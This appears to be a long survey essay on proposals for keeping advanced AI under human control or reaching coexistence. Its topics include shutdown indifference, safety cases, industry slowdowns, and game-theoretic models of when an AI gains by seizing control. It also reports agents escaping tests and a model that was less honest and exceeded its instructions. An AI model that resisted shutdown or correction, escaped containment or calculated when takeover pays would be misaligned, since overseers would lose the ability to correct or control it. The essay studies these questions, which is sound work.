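In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents whose preferences satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. He proposes training AI to have no preference between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. Such an AI would still prefer doing a good day's work to doing a bad one, but it would not prefer running for a year to running for a day, so it would give up nothing to stay switched on. This is a better safeguard than the off-switch game provides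 because it doesn't require the AI's other goals to be right. Developers would still have to confirm that training had produced these preferences and not just behaviour that looked like them, a difficulty MIRI raises about goals of every kind.

### An AI that answers questions

An AI without goals would have no reason to resist being switched off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such a system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues count an earlier proposal of Bengio's among the central examples of guaranteed safe AI.

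Keeping several theories at once is important for safety. A company might want to know, for example, whether a new pesticide will poison a river. The theory that fits the data best has a probability of 70 per cent and predicts a 1 per cent chance of poisoning. A rival theory, with a probability of 30 per cent, predicts a 20 per cent chance. A system that used only the best theory would put the risk at 1 per cent, while one that weighed both by their probabilities would put it at 6.7 per cent and reject the pesticide if the company's limit were 5 per cent.

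Bengio also proposes using the system as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if the chance was too high. This could supply the "judge" that Melo and colleagues assumed exists. But the guardrail would have to predict consequences about as well as the agent does, or it could miss harmful actions.

Users could also easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would earn the most money and carrying out the answer. So the proposal offers a safer kind of machine, but it can't by itself stop people from building agents. It also depends on whether a system trained to predict the world would have no aims of its own. If so, developers could get much of the scientific benefit of superintelligence without facing the contest that Aguirre describes.

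### Control by institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think this debate puts too much weight on the AI model itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can control AI much as they have controlled electricity and the internet, though without a guarantee. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning what it can affect, and argue that people decide how much power to give it. Companies can restrict each system to the access it needs, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that cut it off when something unusual happens.

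Whether an action is harmful also often depends on things outside the model. An AI that writes an email asking customers to update their bank details may be helping a bank or a fraudster, and the text could be the same in both cases. The email provider and the bank have a better chance than the AI of spotting the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore invest in resilience, so that society can absorb and recover from failures. They expect to have time because organisations take decades to adopt a new technology fully, and are slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

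This argument is strong for an AI that a hospital or power company is considering buying, but weaker for one that a developer is still testing. The agents in the July break-in reached the outside world from OpenAI's own tests, without any customer having to adopt them. People did recover from that failure, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But resilience depends on learning from failures, so the early ones must be survivable and the later ones must not come too quickly.

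In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, just as misaligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That forecast may be wrong, but if it is even roughly right, institutions that adapt over decades will be too slow to respond.

### Safety cases

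Developers now say they should have to argue that their most advanced systems are safe before going further. In aviation and nuclear power, companies do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The burden of proof is on the company rather than its critics.

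On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on the most advanced ("frontier") models. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives rewards for success. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that matching the rigour of aviation will be hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

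The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the technical guidelines, which cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating and should track whether it recognises tests. The automated graders that assign rewards should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide what it is thinking. Developers should also use partly trained models to attack the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models.

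According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's rules also require a colleague from another team to look for flaws in each safety case and write a "dissent report". Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, training stops automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

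A one-person veto is a real restraint because a single doubtful reviewer can stop a very expensive project, but the reviewers all work for the company that wants to finish it. The practices should also make failure less likely, but they don't quantify the remaining risk, as Dalrymple and colleagues would want. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the plan would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully carried it out, though he didn't know whether it would be enough. The article also discusses OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest with users in tests than the previous model and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Withholding a model is a crude form of control, but it works as long as the tests detect the problem and the model can't escape.

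OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by November. It also describes "defense in depth", the use of several layers of protection in case one fails. OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment, so during training it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring, and it thinks frontier models should train without live internet access.

The benefit of layering safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two independent safeguards each fail one time in *n*, both fail together one time in *n*². Four independent layers that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions would therefore together miss only one in 10,000. But suppose that 1 per cent of dangerous actions defeat all four layers for the same reason, perhaps because the model has worked out how the whole system operates. The combined failure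 rate is then at least 1 per cent, 100 times the rate for independent layers, and adding a fifth layer with the same weakness wouldn't bring it below 1 per cent. An ordinary fault is unlikely to trigger such a weakness, but a capable AI searching for one might find it.

### Slowing down so that safety can catch up

All this work takes time. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards at a smaller scale. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that its progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it.

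To illustrate his reasoning, suppose that each new generation of models needs 12 months of safety work and that a new generation arrives every six months. After two years, developers will have four generations to make safe but will have done only half the work. If a generation arrived every 12 months instead, developers could keep up. Slowing down would help much less if each generation needed more work than the last, and not at all if no amount of work could make superintelligence safe, as Yampolskiy believes.

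Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers present models an almost endless source of evidence.

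He proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the call for a slowdown, but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

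Governments were less welcoming. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The companies can carry out only part of the plan without governments because, as Amodei acknowledges, some kinds of coordination between them are legally difficult.

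In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators within companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier AI more generally. He still considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

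Amodei wrote that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. People can never eliminate the risks, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if it is true. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. They disagree about whether similar work will be enough for superintelligence. Amodei's examples show that developers can lower the risk, but don't establish that they can lower it far enough.

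*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Because the limits would be shared, a cautious company would not lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but it has not decided where to set the first limit or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

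## The case for a legal and economic bargain between humans and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein ask what the law could do if safety cases, off switches and slower development fail to keep AI under human direction, and companies build capable AI systems with goals of their own. They propose giving these systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their aim is human survival, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. They argue that if AI systems could earn and keep wealth, humans and AI would both gain more from trade than from fighting.

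The proposal is meant for AI of moderate power, which might escape human control but can't be sure of winning a war. People can switch off weaker systems. Rights would make no difference to an AI that could destroy humanity without risking or losing anything. Salib and Goldstein write that "We are dead either way" if the first serious candidates for rights are that powerful.

### Why both sides attack

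Under current law, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, and the company could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The company would gain from the replacement, but an AI that can plan ahead would have a reason to resist it. Police and governments would take the owner's side, which would give the AI a reason to treat all of humanity as an opponent.

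Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is any attempt to stop the other side permanently from pursuing its goals, so for humans it includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. Higher numbers are better:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
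| AIs ignore | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore the AIs' dominant strategy, because it gives them a higher payoff whichever option humans choose. The same is true for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had ignored each other. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium.

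The numbers are based on four assumptions: a successful attacker can take the loser's resources, attacks destroy some of those resources, attacking is better than waiting to be attacked, and a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose by breaking the law.

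### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

The obvious remedy is to forbid people to delete an AI or change its goals without good reason. Owners could still make the AI work almost entirely for them, which Salib and Goldstein call exploiting it. The AI could obey or attack:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| AIs obey | AIs 1,500; humans 3,500 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

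This produces a peaceful equilibrium in which humans exploit the AIs and the AIs obey. The AIs get 1,500 instead of the 1,000 they would get by rebelling, and humans get 3,500 instead of 3,000. But humans are safe only while they go on exploiting the AIs. If humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs would gain by attacking.

Whether the right works also depends on the exact payoffs. The right moves value from humans to AIs. It must give the AIs more than 1,000, or they will rebel. It must also leave humans more than 3,000, or humans will prefer to ignore the AIs, which will then attack. With 5,000 to divide, both conditions can hold. Salib and Goldstein show that if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999, no division satisfies both, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. With their other figures unchanged, the right can work only if a one-sided attack is worth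 more than 4,000.

The AIs would also have to believe that the right would last. Humans give something up every day they honour it, so they always have a motive to withdraw it, and a stronger one if they expect the AIs to grow more powerful. AIs that foresaw this would attack first.

### How trade changes the game

Contracts leave both parties better off, so keeping them is not a sacrifice. Salib and Goldstein begin with an ordinary sale. The buyer values the goods more than the seller does, but each would like to take what the other offers and give nothing back. The table gives the buyer's payoff first:

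| What happens | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the buyer breaks it | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Only the seller breaks it | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Both break it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a court, the sale is a small prisoner's dilemma and nobody trades. A court lets the injured party sue and makes the other side pay. Legal costs then leave both with slightly less than if they had kept the bargain.

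Humans and AIs could not use a contract to promise not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left and nobody to sue. But they could make ordinary bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine for a laboratory in return for computing time to use as it likes. If both keep the bargain, each gains 3. If the laboratory takes the vaccine but withholds the computing time, the AI sues and each ends up with 2. So the laboratory does better to provide it and the AI does better to deliver the vaccine, and they can then make another bargain.

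In any round, either side could attack and collect 5,000, far more than the 3 it would gain by trading. But an attack ends the game, and with it any further gains from trade. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that an AI expecting a long series of bargains would rather trade than fight, and that humans would too.

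This calculation makes peace look easier than it is because it leaves out discounting, the practice of giving future gains less weight than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each round counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds will reach 5,000. The discount has to be below 0.06 per cent a round. That is not very demanding with one round a day, since it allows a discount of almost 20 per cent a year, but with one round a year the players would have to be extraordinarily patient. The bargain therefore needs frequent or valuable trade, and Salib and Goldstein do envisage billions of contracts.

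The model also fixes the attacker's total at 5,000 however long the two sides have traded, as if an attacker gave up everything it had earned. A real attacker might keep its earnings. It would then compare 5,000 with the value of future trade, so a long history of peaceful trade would not by itself restrain it. Salib and Goldstein do recognise that peace requires a game with no fixed end. If both sides knew which round was last, each would attack in that round. Expecting this, each would have a reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the start.

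Contracts are of little use without other rights. An AI that couldn't own property would lose whatever it earned. If people could destroy it without penalty, their offers would be closer to threats. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants could no longer recover their loans when a debtor went to prison, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants.

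They would not give AIs every right that people have. A right to improve themselves could upset the balance of power, and a right to copy themselves could let AIs quickly outnumber people. A right to privacy could let AIs hide new abilities, and war is more likely when each side misjudges the other's strength. They take no firm position on whether AIs should be allowed to vote.

The case for a bargain draws on evidence from human history that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. This supports the general idea but is weak evidence about AI, since none of these groups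 could copy itself or multiply its abilities within a few years.

### The confrontation model

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) focuses on the AI's decision. In each period, the AI earns a reward, set here at 1, and humans permanently shut it down with probability *p*. It can instead seize control at a one-time cost *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures the AI's patience, so a reward next period is worth γ times the same reward now.

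An AI that never fights can expect 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)) in total. One that seizes control immediately gets nothing in the first period, pays *C* and then earns 1 in every later period, for a total of γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. The incentive to confront humans, written Δ, is the difference:

Δ = γ/(1 − γ) − *C* − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

| Patience (γ) | Chance of shutdown per period (*p*) | Cost of takeover (*C*) | Incentive to confront (Δ) |
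|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 per cent | 1 | +47.7 |
| 0.99 | 1 per cent | 50 | −1.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 per cent | 3 | +0.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 per cent | 5 | −1.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 per cent | 1 | −1.3 |

Saklakov argues that no stable peace is possible if Δ is zero or more. The AI would lose nothing by fighting, and humans who knew this would shut it down first. If Δ is negative, the AI would lose by fighting, and peace can be an equilibrium. (At exactly zero, peace is still a Nash equilibrium in the usual sense. Saklakov's point is that humans would be unwise to rely on an AI that didn't care either way.)

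Δ is lower when the AI would lose more in carrying out a takeover, is less patient, or is less likely to be shut down. Alignment also lowers Δ, because Saklakov treats an aligned AI as one that would lose more by harming people or seizing power than it could possibly gain. Peace then follows almost by definition, which leaves open how developers would produce such an AI or check that they had.

People want an off switch for safety, but in this model, the more likely they are to use it, the more an AI with its own goals gains by disabling it. The patient AI in the first row would gain from fighting unless the chance of shutdown fell below about 0.02 per cent per period. The model also assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt led to permanent shutdown, the same AI would need about a 52 per cent chance of success to make fighting worthwhile, so good defences could deter even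 a misaligned AI from fighting.

The two models differ on whether a right not to be shut down would be enough. In Saklakov's model, a firm guarantee would be enough because the AI earns its full reward under human rule and shutdown is its only risk. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the AI also loses by having to spend its time on human goals, and it could gain by taking human resources. Their model better fits an AI that wants as many resources as it can get, while Saklakov's better fits one that mainly wants to continue its work undisturbed.

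Saklakov does not include trade, but his formula can show how much trade would have to add to an AI's reward to make peace the better choice. If trade raised the reward in each period and a takeover would end trade, the increase would have to be about 95 per cent for the AI in the first row. If legal protection also cut the chance of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, an increase of about 8 per cent would be enough. This supports Salib and Goldstein's view that AIs would need protection from harm as well as the right to trade.

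### Two equilibria instead of one

In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless because a player does better by attacking even when certain that the other will be peaceful. In an assurance game, each player prefers peace if the other is peaceful and prefers to attack if the other attacks. This game has two equilibria, peace and mutual attack, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

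Contract rights would turn the human-AI game from the first kind into the second. If both sides trade for long enough, each earns more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking, so mutual trade becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack remains one too, because a side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing. Saklakov's game also has both equilibria when Δ is negative. He points out that humans who could not tell that an AI had no wish to fight might attack it.

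How much trust peace requires depends on the value of trade. If there is a probability *q* that the other side will attack at the start, and trade is worth *V*, then trading has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*V*. Attacking has an expected value of 5,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q*. On Salib and Goldstein's figures, this gives the following limits:

| Rounds of trade expected | Value of trade to each side | Trading is better if the chance of attack is below |
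|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1 per cent |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50 per cent |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80 per cent |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 96 per cent |

Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation in their game is "risk dominant", which here means that trading is the better choice even if the other side has a 50% chance of attacking. Their figures support this only if each side expects more than 2,000 rounds. At 1,667 rounds, where trading first becomes better than attacking, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the other side will attack is enough to start a war.

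This is one reason they would grant rights early, before AIs are strong enough to threaten anyone. People could take everything a weak AI produced, so paying it instead would be a costly and therefore believable sign that people meant to trade. On this view, rights could help in this way even if the law could not change either side's payoffs.

### Objections to the models

Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as single players, though neither group is one. They reply that standard models of war treat whole nations this way, and that many copies of one AI with the same goals might well act together. The agents in the July break-in did coordinate, which makes the assumption plausible for AIs. It is less convincing for humans because, as Salib and Goldstein observe, a company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Trade would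 also divide people, since a laboratory that bought vaccines directly from an AI would gain while the AI's owner lost the income. Peace may therefore be best for humanity as a whole but against the interests of the people who decide whether to shut an AI down. Salib and Goldstein accept that companies are unlikely to give their older systems bank accounts voluntarily, so they want the law to require it.

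Several AIs with different goals would complicate matters further. Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with a non-negative incentive to seize power could draw all the others into conflict.

The payoffs are also invented. Salib and Goldstein answer that only their order matters, and that they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. But the order is uncertain too. If war were so destructive that a one-sided attack was worth only 2,500, peace would be an equilibrium even without new rights. If mutual attack were worse than being attacked alone, the game would be "chicken", in which each side wants to attack if the other backs down and to back down if the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge these alternatives and say some of their results depend on the payoffs. Their model shows how rights could make peace possible, but it is not evidence that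 humans and AIs will go to war without them.

The bargain also needs courts that can enforce judgments against AIs. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would make this possible, since an AI with money has something to lose. A court could fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business. Regulators could require AIs to record how they use computing power and to hand over copies of their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. These measures should work while an AI keeps its money in a human bank and runs on computers that the authorities can find, but they would work much less well against an AI with hidden copies abroad. Salib and Goldstein concede that neither side can promise not to capture or destroy the courts themselves, so small contracts are enforceable only as long as both sides prefer peace for other reasons.

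AIs would also have to trust the courts and the parliaments that could tax away their earnings. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contract rights without the vote, because governments that robbed them would lose the benefits of their trade.

The most serious objection is that rights would make AIs rich, and they could use the money to become powerful enough to attack humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs of moderate power would attack anyway if they had no rights, so at worst rights delay the conflict. They accept that a delayed war could be worse for humans if an AI used its wealth to become so strong that it no longer feared war or gained anything from trade. They argue that AIs would take longer to reach this point than it seems, partly because of comparative advantage, the principle that both parties can gain from trade even when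 one is better at everything.

Under this proposal, AIs would have duties as well as rights. The law could forbid them from improving themselves without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. People could also prepare to destroy the world's capacity to make advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would harm the AIs far more than it would harm humans.

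The claim that rights can only delay a war depends on the model's assumption that war is otherwise almost certain. If AIs without rights would have stayed peaceful or under control, giving them wealth could create a new danger. Salib and Goldstein say that if AIs did something terrifying, people would unite to override their rights. This makes granting rights too early less risky, but it also gives AIs a reason to doubt that the rights will last. The proposal works best if people would withdraw the rights only after an attack and AIs believe this.

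### Where the law stands

The law in late 2026 is far from this proposal. Salib and Goldstein write that under current law AI systems have neither rights nor duties, however capable they are. An AI can't make an enforceable contract on its own behalf, and its owner can take any money it is paid or forbid it to bargain at all. They stress that non-human contracting parties are not new, since corporations can already own property, make contracts and sue.

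Some American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law against it in 2022, and Utah passed one in 2024 that stops government bodies in the state from recognising an AI as a legal person. In Ohio, state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced a bill in 2025 that would ban AI personhood and declare AI systems "nonsentient entities". According to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, the bill would also stop them from owning property, managing bank accounts or running companies, and would hold their human owners or developers responsible for any harm they caused. The ban on owning property would be enough to prevent Salib and Goldstein's bargain, because an AI that can't own anything has no reason to sell its work.

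California has instead dealt with responsibility for harm. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that since 1 January 2026, people or companies sued over harm from an AI they developed, modified or used cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The rule doesn't address whether an AI could make a contract. If AIs could own property and be sued, lawmakers would have to decide when the AI should pay for harm it caused and when its developer should.

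## The case for coexistence based on AI motives or on many AIs

Other proposals for coexistence rely on the motives of AI systems, on many AI systems keeping one another in check, or on the forces that let different species live side by side, rather than on a bargain like Salib and Goldstein's.

### Maternal care

In August 2025, at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", so that it would still care about people after becoming far more capable than they are. His reason, according to Egan in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, was that companies would fail to keep AI submissive, because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any restraint. He expected a smart AI to quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. He said the only model we have of a less intelligent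 being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

The arrangement would last because the AI would not want to change it. Hinton said most AI mothers would keep their maternal instinct "because they don't want us to die". Similarly, a woman who loves her children would refuse a pill that stopped her loving them. But MIRI uses the same reasoning to predict that an AI with the wrong goal would resist correction. If training produced an AI that cared about people's safety but not their freedom, the AI would also resist attempts to correct that mistake.

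A baby controls its mother only in a limited sense. Its crying gets her attention, but she decides how to respond, and she will have it vaccinated even if it objects. This is close to Yampolskiy's delegated control, in which the AI chooses the goal as well as the means. Babies also grow up, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who heads the company World Labs, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

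Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build such an instinct. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he said he had held this view for only a few months, and stressed how much evolution it took to shape maternal instincts. Developers have only training, which might produce a system that acts as if it cares but does not. Maternal care also favors the mother's own child. Fortune (2025) describes Hinton's model as a mother who cares for her baby "at all costs", but an AI that felt this way about its own users might harm everyone else. And if a few AI mothers lost the instinct while most kept it, somebody would have to restrain those few.

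### Values that both sides shape

Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wants humans and AI to shape their shared values together. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence with a will of its own could not accept values that people simply imposed on it. Their framework combines external oversight with "intrinsic proactive alignment", which would come from within the AI. The values would last because the AI had helped to form them, and oversight would provide some protection if it rejected them anyway.

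This leaves open whose values would prevail. Suppose people and an AI start at 0 and 1 on some question, and in each round people move 4 per cent of the way towards the AI's position while the AI moves 1 per cent of the way towards theirs. They will eventually converge on 0.8. The side that is harder to persuade has more influence over the result, and a superintelligence might be very hard to persuade. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng himself hopes that superintelligence will be "superaltruistic" but asks what will happen if it is the opposite.

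### Raising an AI to independence

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) argue that an advanced AI may become a "subject", an entity with its own intentions, norms and continuing identity. They expect that trying to control such an AI would provoke it to rebel. They instead propose "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which developers guide an AI firmly at first and hand over decisions as it proves cooperative. Developers would also negotiate with the AI over its goals and updates. The aim is for the AI to hold its values as its own, so that it keeps them after people can no longer control it.

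Mossakowski and Grass use the Berge equilibrium to explain why peace would then be stable. In a Berge equilibrium, neither party could make the other better off by changing its own strategy, whereas in a Nash equilibrium neither could make itself better off. If two parties play *s* and *t* and receive payoffs *A*(*s*, *t*) and *B*(*s*, *t*), the pair of strategies is a Berge equilibrium when *A*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *A*(*s*, *t*′) for every alternative *t*′ and *B*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *B*(*s*′, *t*) for every *s*′.

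In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium. With the same payoffs, peace is the only Berge equilibrium, because that definition assumes that each side wants what is best for the other. When both sides are at peace, the AIs get 3,000, and humans could only reduce that by attacking. When both sides attack, humans could raise the AIs' payoff from 1,000 to 5,000 by stopping, so mutual attack is not a Berge equilibrium.

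Mossakowski and Grass give three conditions for such an equilibrium. Each side must know what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to provide it, and be able to detect and penalise betrayal. They write that current AI development meets none of these conditions. Developers cannot read an AI's goals, and AI systems have no reason to think humans are maximising their welfare and no way to deal with humans who betray them. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that people should win an AI's trust by surrendering first, which Mossakowski and Grass reject as far too pessimistic. They would rather people showed that they can cooperate and offered creativity and surprise that an AI could not produce itself.

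Mossakowski and Grass also admit that once AI surpasses human capabilities, humans "cannot enforce an equilibrium any longer". They therefore turn to Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc's hypothesis that people prefer to follow their own moral norms whatever the material consequences. If an AI had such a norm against attacking, peace would not need enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an AI gains 2,000 by attacking peaceful humans, so keeping the norm would have to be worth more than 2,000 to it. If the AI grew stronger and could gain 20,000, the norm would have to be worth more than 20,000 or hold whatever the stakes. Mossakowski and Grass note that Capraro and Perc studied only single encounters, and they leave open whether a stable equilibrium between humans and AI exists.

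They would support these norms with shared signals, such as scientific risk models or a publicly negotiated constitution. Both sides could use these signals to coordinate, as drivers use traffic lights. Like reassurance, such signals help in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The practical evidence comes from Cade, a group of AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude, which emailed Mossakowski and Grass after they published an earlier version of their paper. Over about three months, Cade's operator went from approving its external actions in advance to checking the results afterwards. Cade also logged occasions when its training conflicted with positions it had written down. It followed its training six times without noticing and held to its own position once. Mossakowski and Grass call the case an initial proof of concept, but they could not establish that Cade had internalised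 its values. The self-reported log is discouraging on this point because Cade usually followed its training instead of the norms it had adopted for itself.

They describe their approach as a bet, though a safer one than trying to control AI forever. Early mistakes would happen while AI was still weak enough for people to recover. But an AI that only pretended to cooperate would earn independence in the same way as a sincere one, and its developers might discover the deception only after they had lost the power to correct the AI.

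### Many AIs with different goals

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, would rely on a society that can restrain AIs, as other adults can restrain grown-up children, instead of shaping every AI's goals. In a 2025 talk covered in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he called for "decentralized cooperation", where people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. He regards proposals to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals as calls for centralised control, driven by fear. In another lecture, covered in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he warned that central authorities could abuse such control and become authoritarian.

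Sutton's arrangement relies on an environment that rewards cooperation. Game theory gives some support to the idea that this does not require a central authority. In the sale described in the previous section, each party gets 3 if both keep the bargain, 5 if it alone cheats and 1 if both cheat. Suppose that each deal is followed by another with probability *w*, and that a single betrayal ends all trust. An honest trader can expect a total of 3/(1 − *w*). A cheat gets 5 now and 1 in each later deal, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honesty does at least as well as cheating when *w* is 50 per cent or more, even without a court.

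The calculation assumes that a cheat must keep dealing with its victim and can never take everything at once, so it fits everyday trade better than a seizure of power. Sutton concedes that humans are often bad at cooperating, and he does not promise that they will stay in charge. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton suggested in 2023 that people might treat some AI systems as citizens rather than tools, and that these systems might eventually become our "successors". A peaceful succession would avoid war, but it would not be a lasting arrangement between humans and AI.

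Others hope that many AIs would check one another. An AI that tried to seize power would threaten the other AIs' plans as well as people's, so those AIs would have a reason to stop it. But Yampolskiy's view of the control problem implies that several AIs are harder to make safe than one, because safety might fail if even one escaped.

Which view is right depends on how many AIs it takes to defeat humanity. Suppose that each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to attack people:

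| Number of AIs | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that all are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2 | 19 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 5 | 41 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| 10 | 65 per cent | One in ten billion |
| 10 copies of one AI | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

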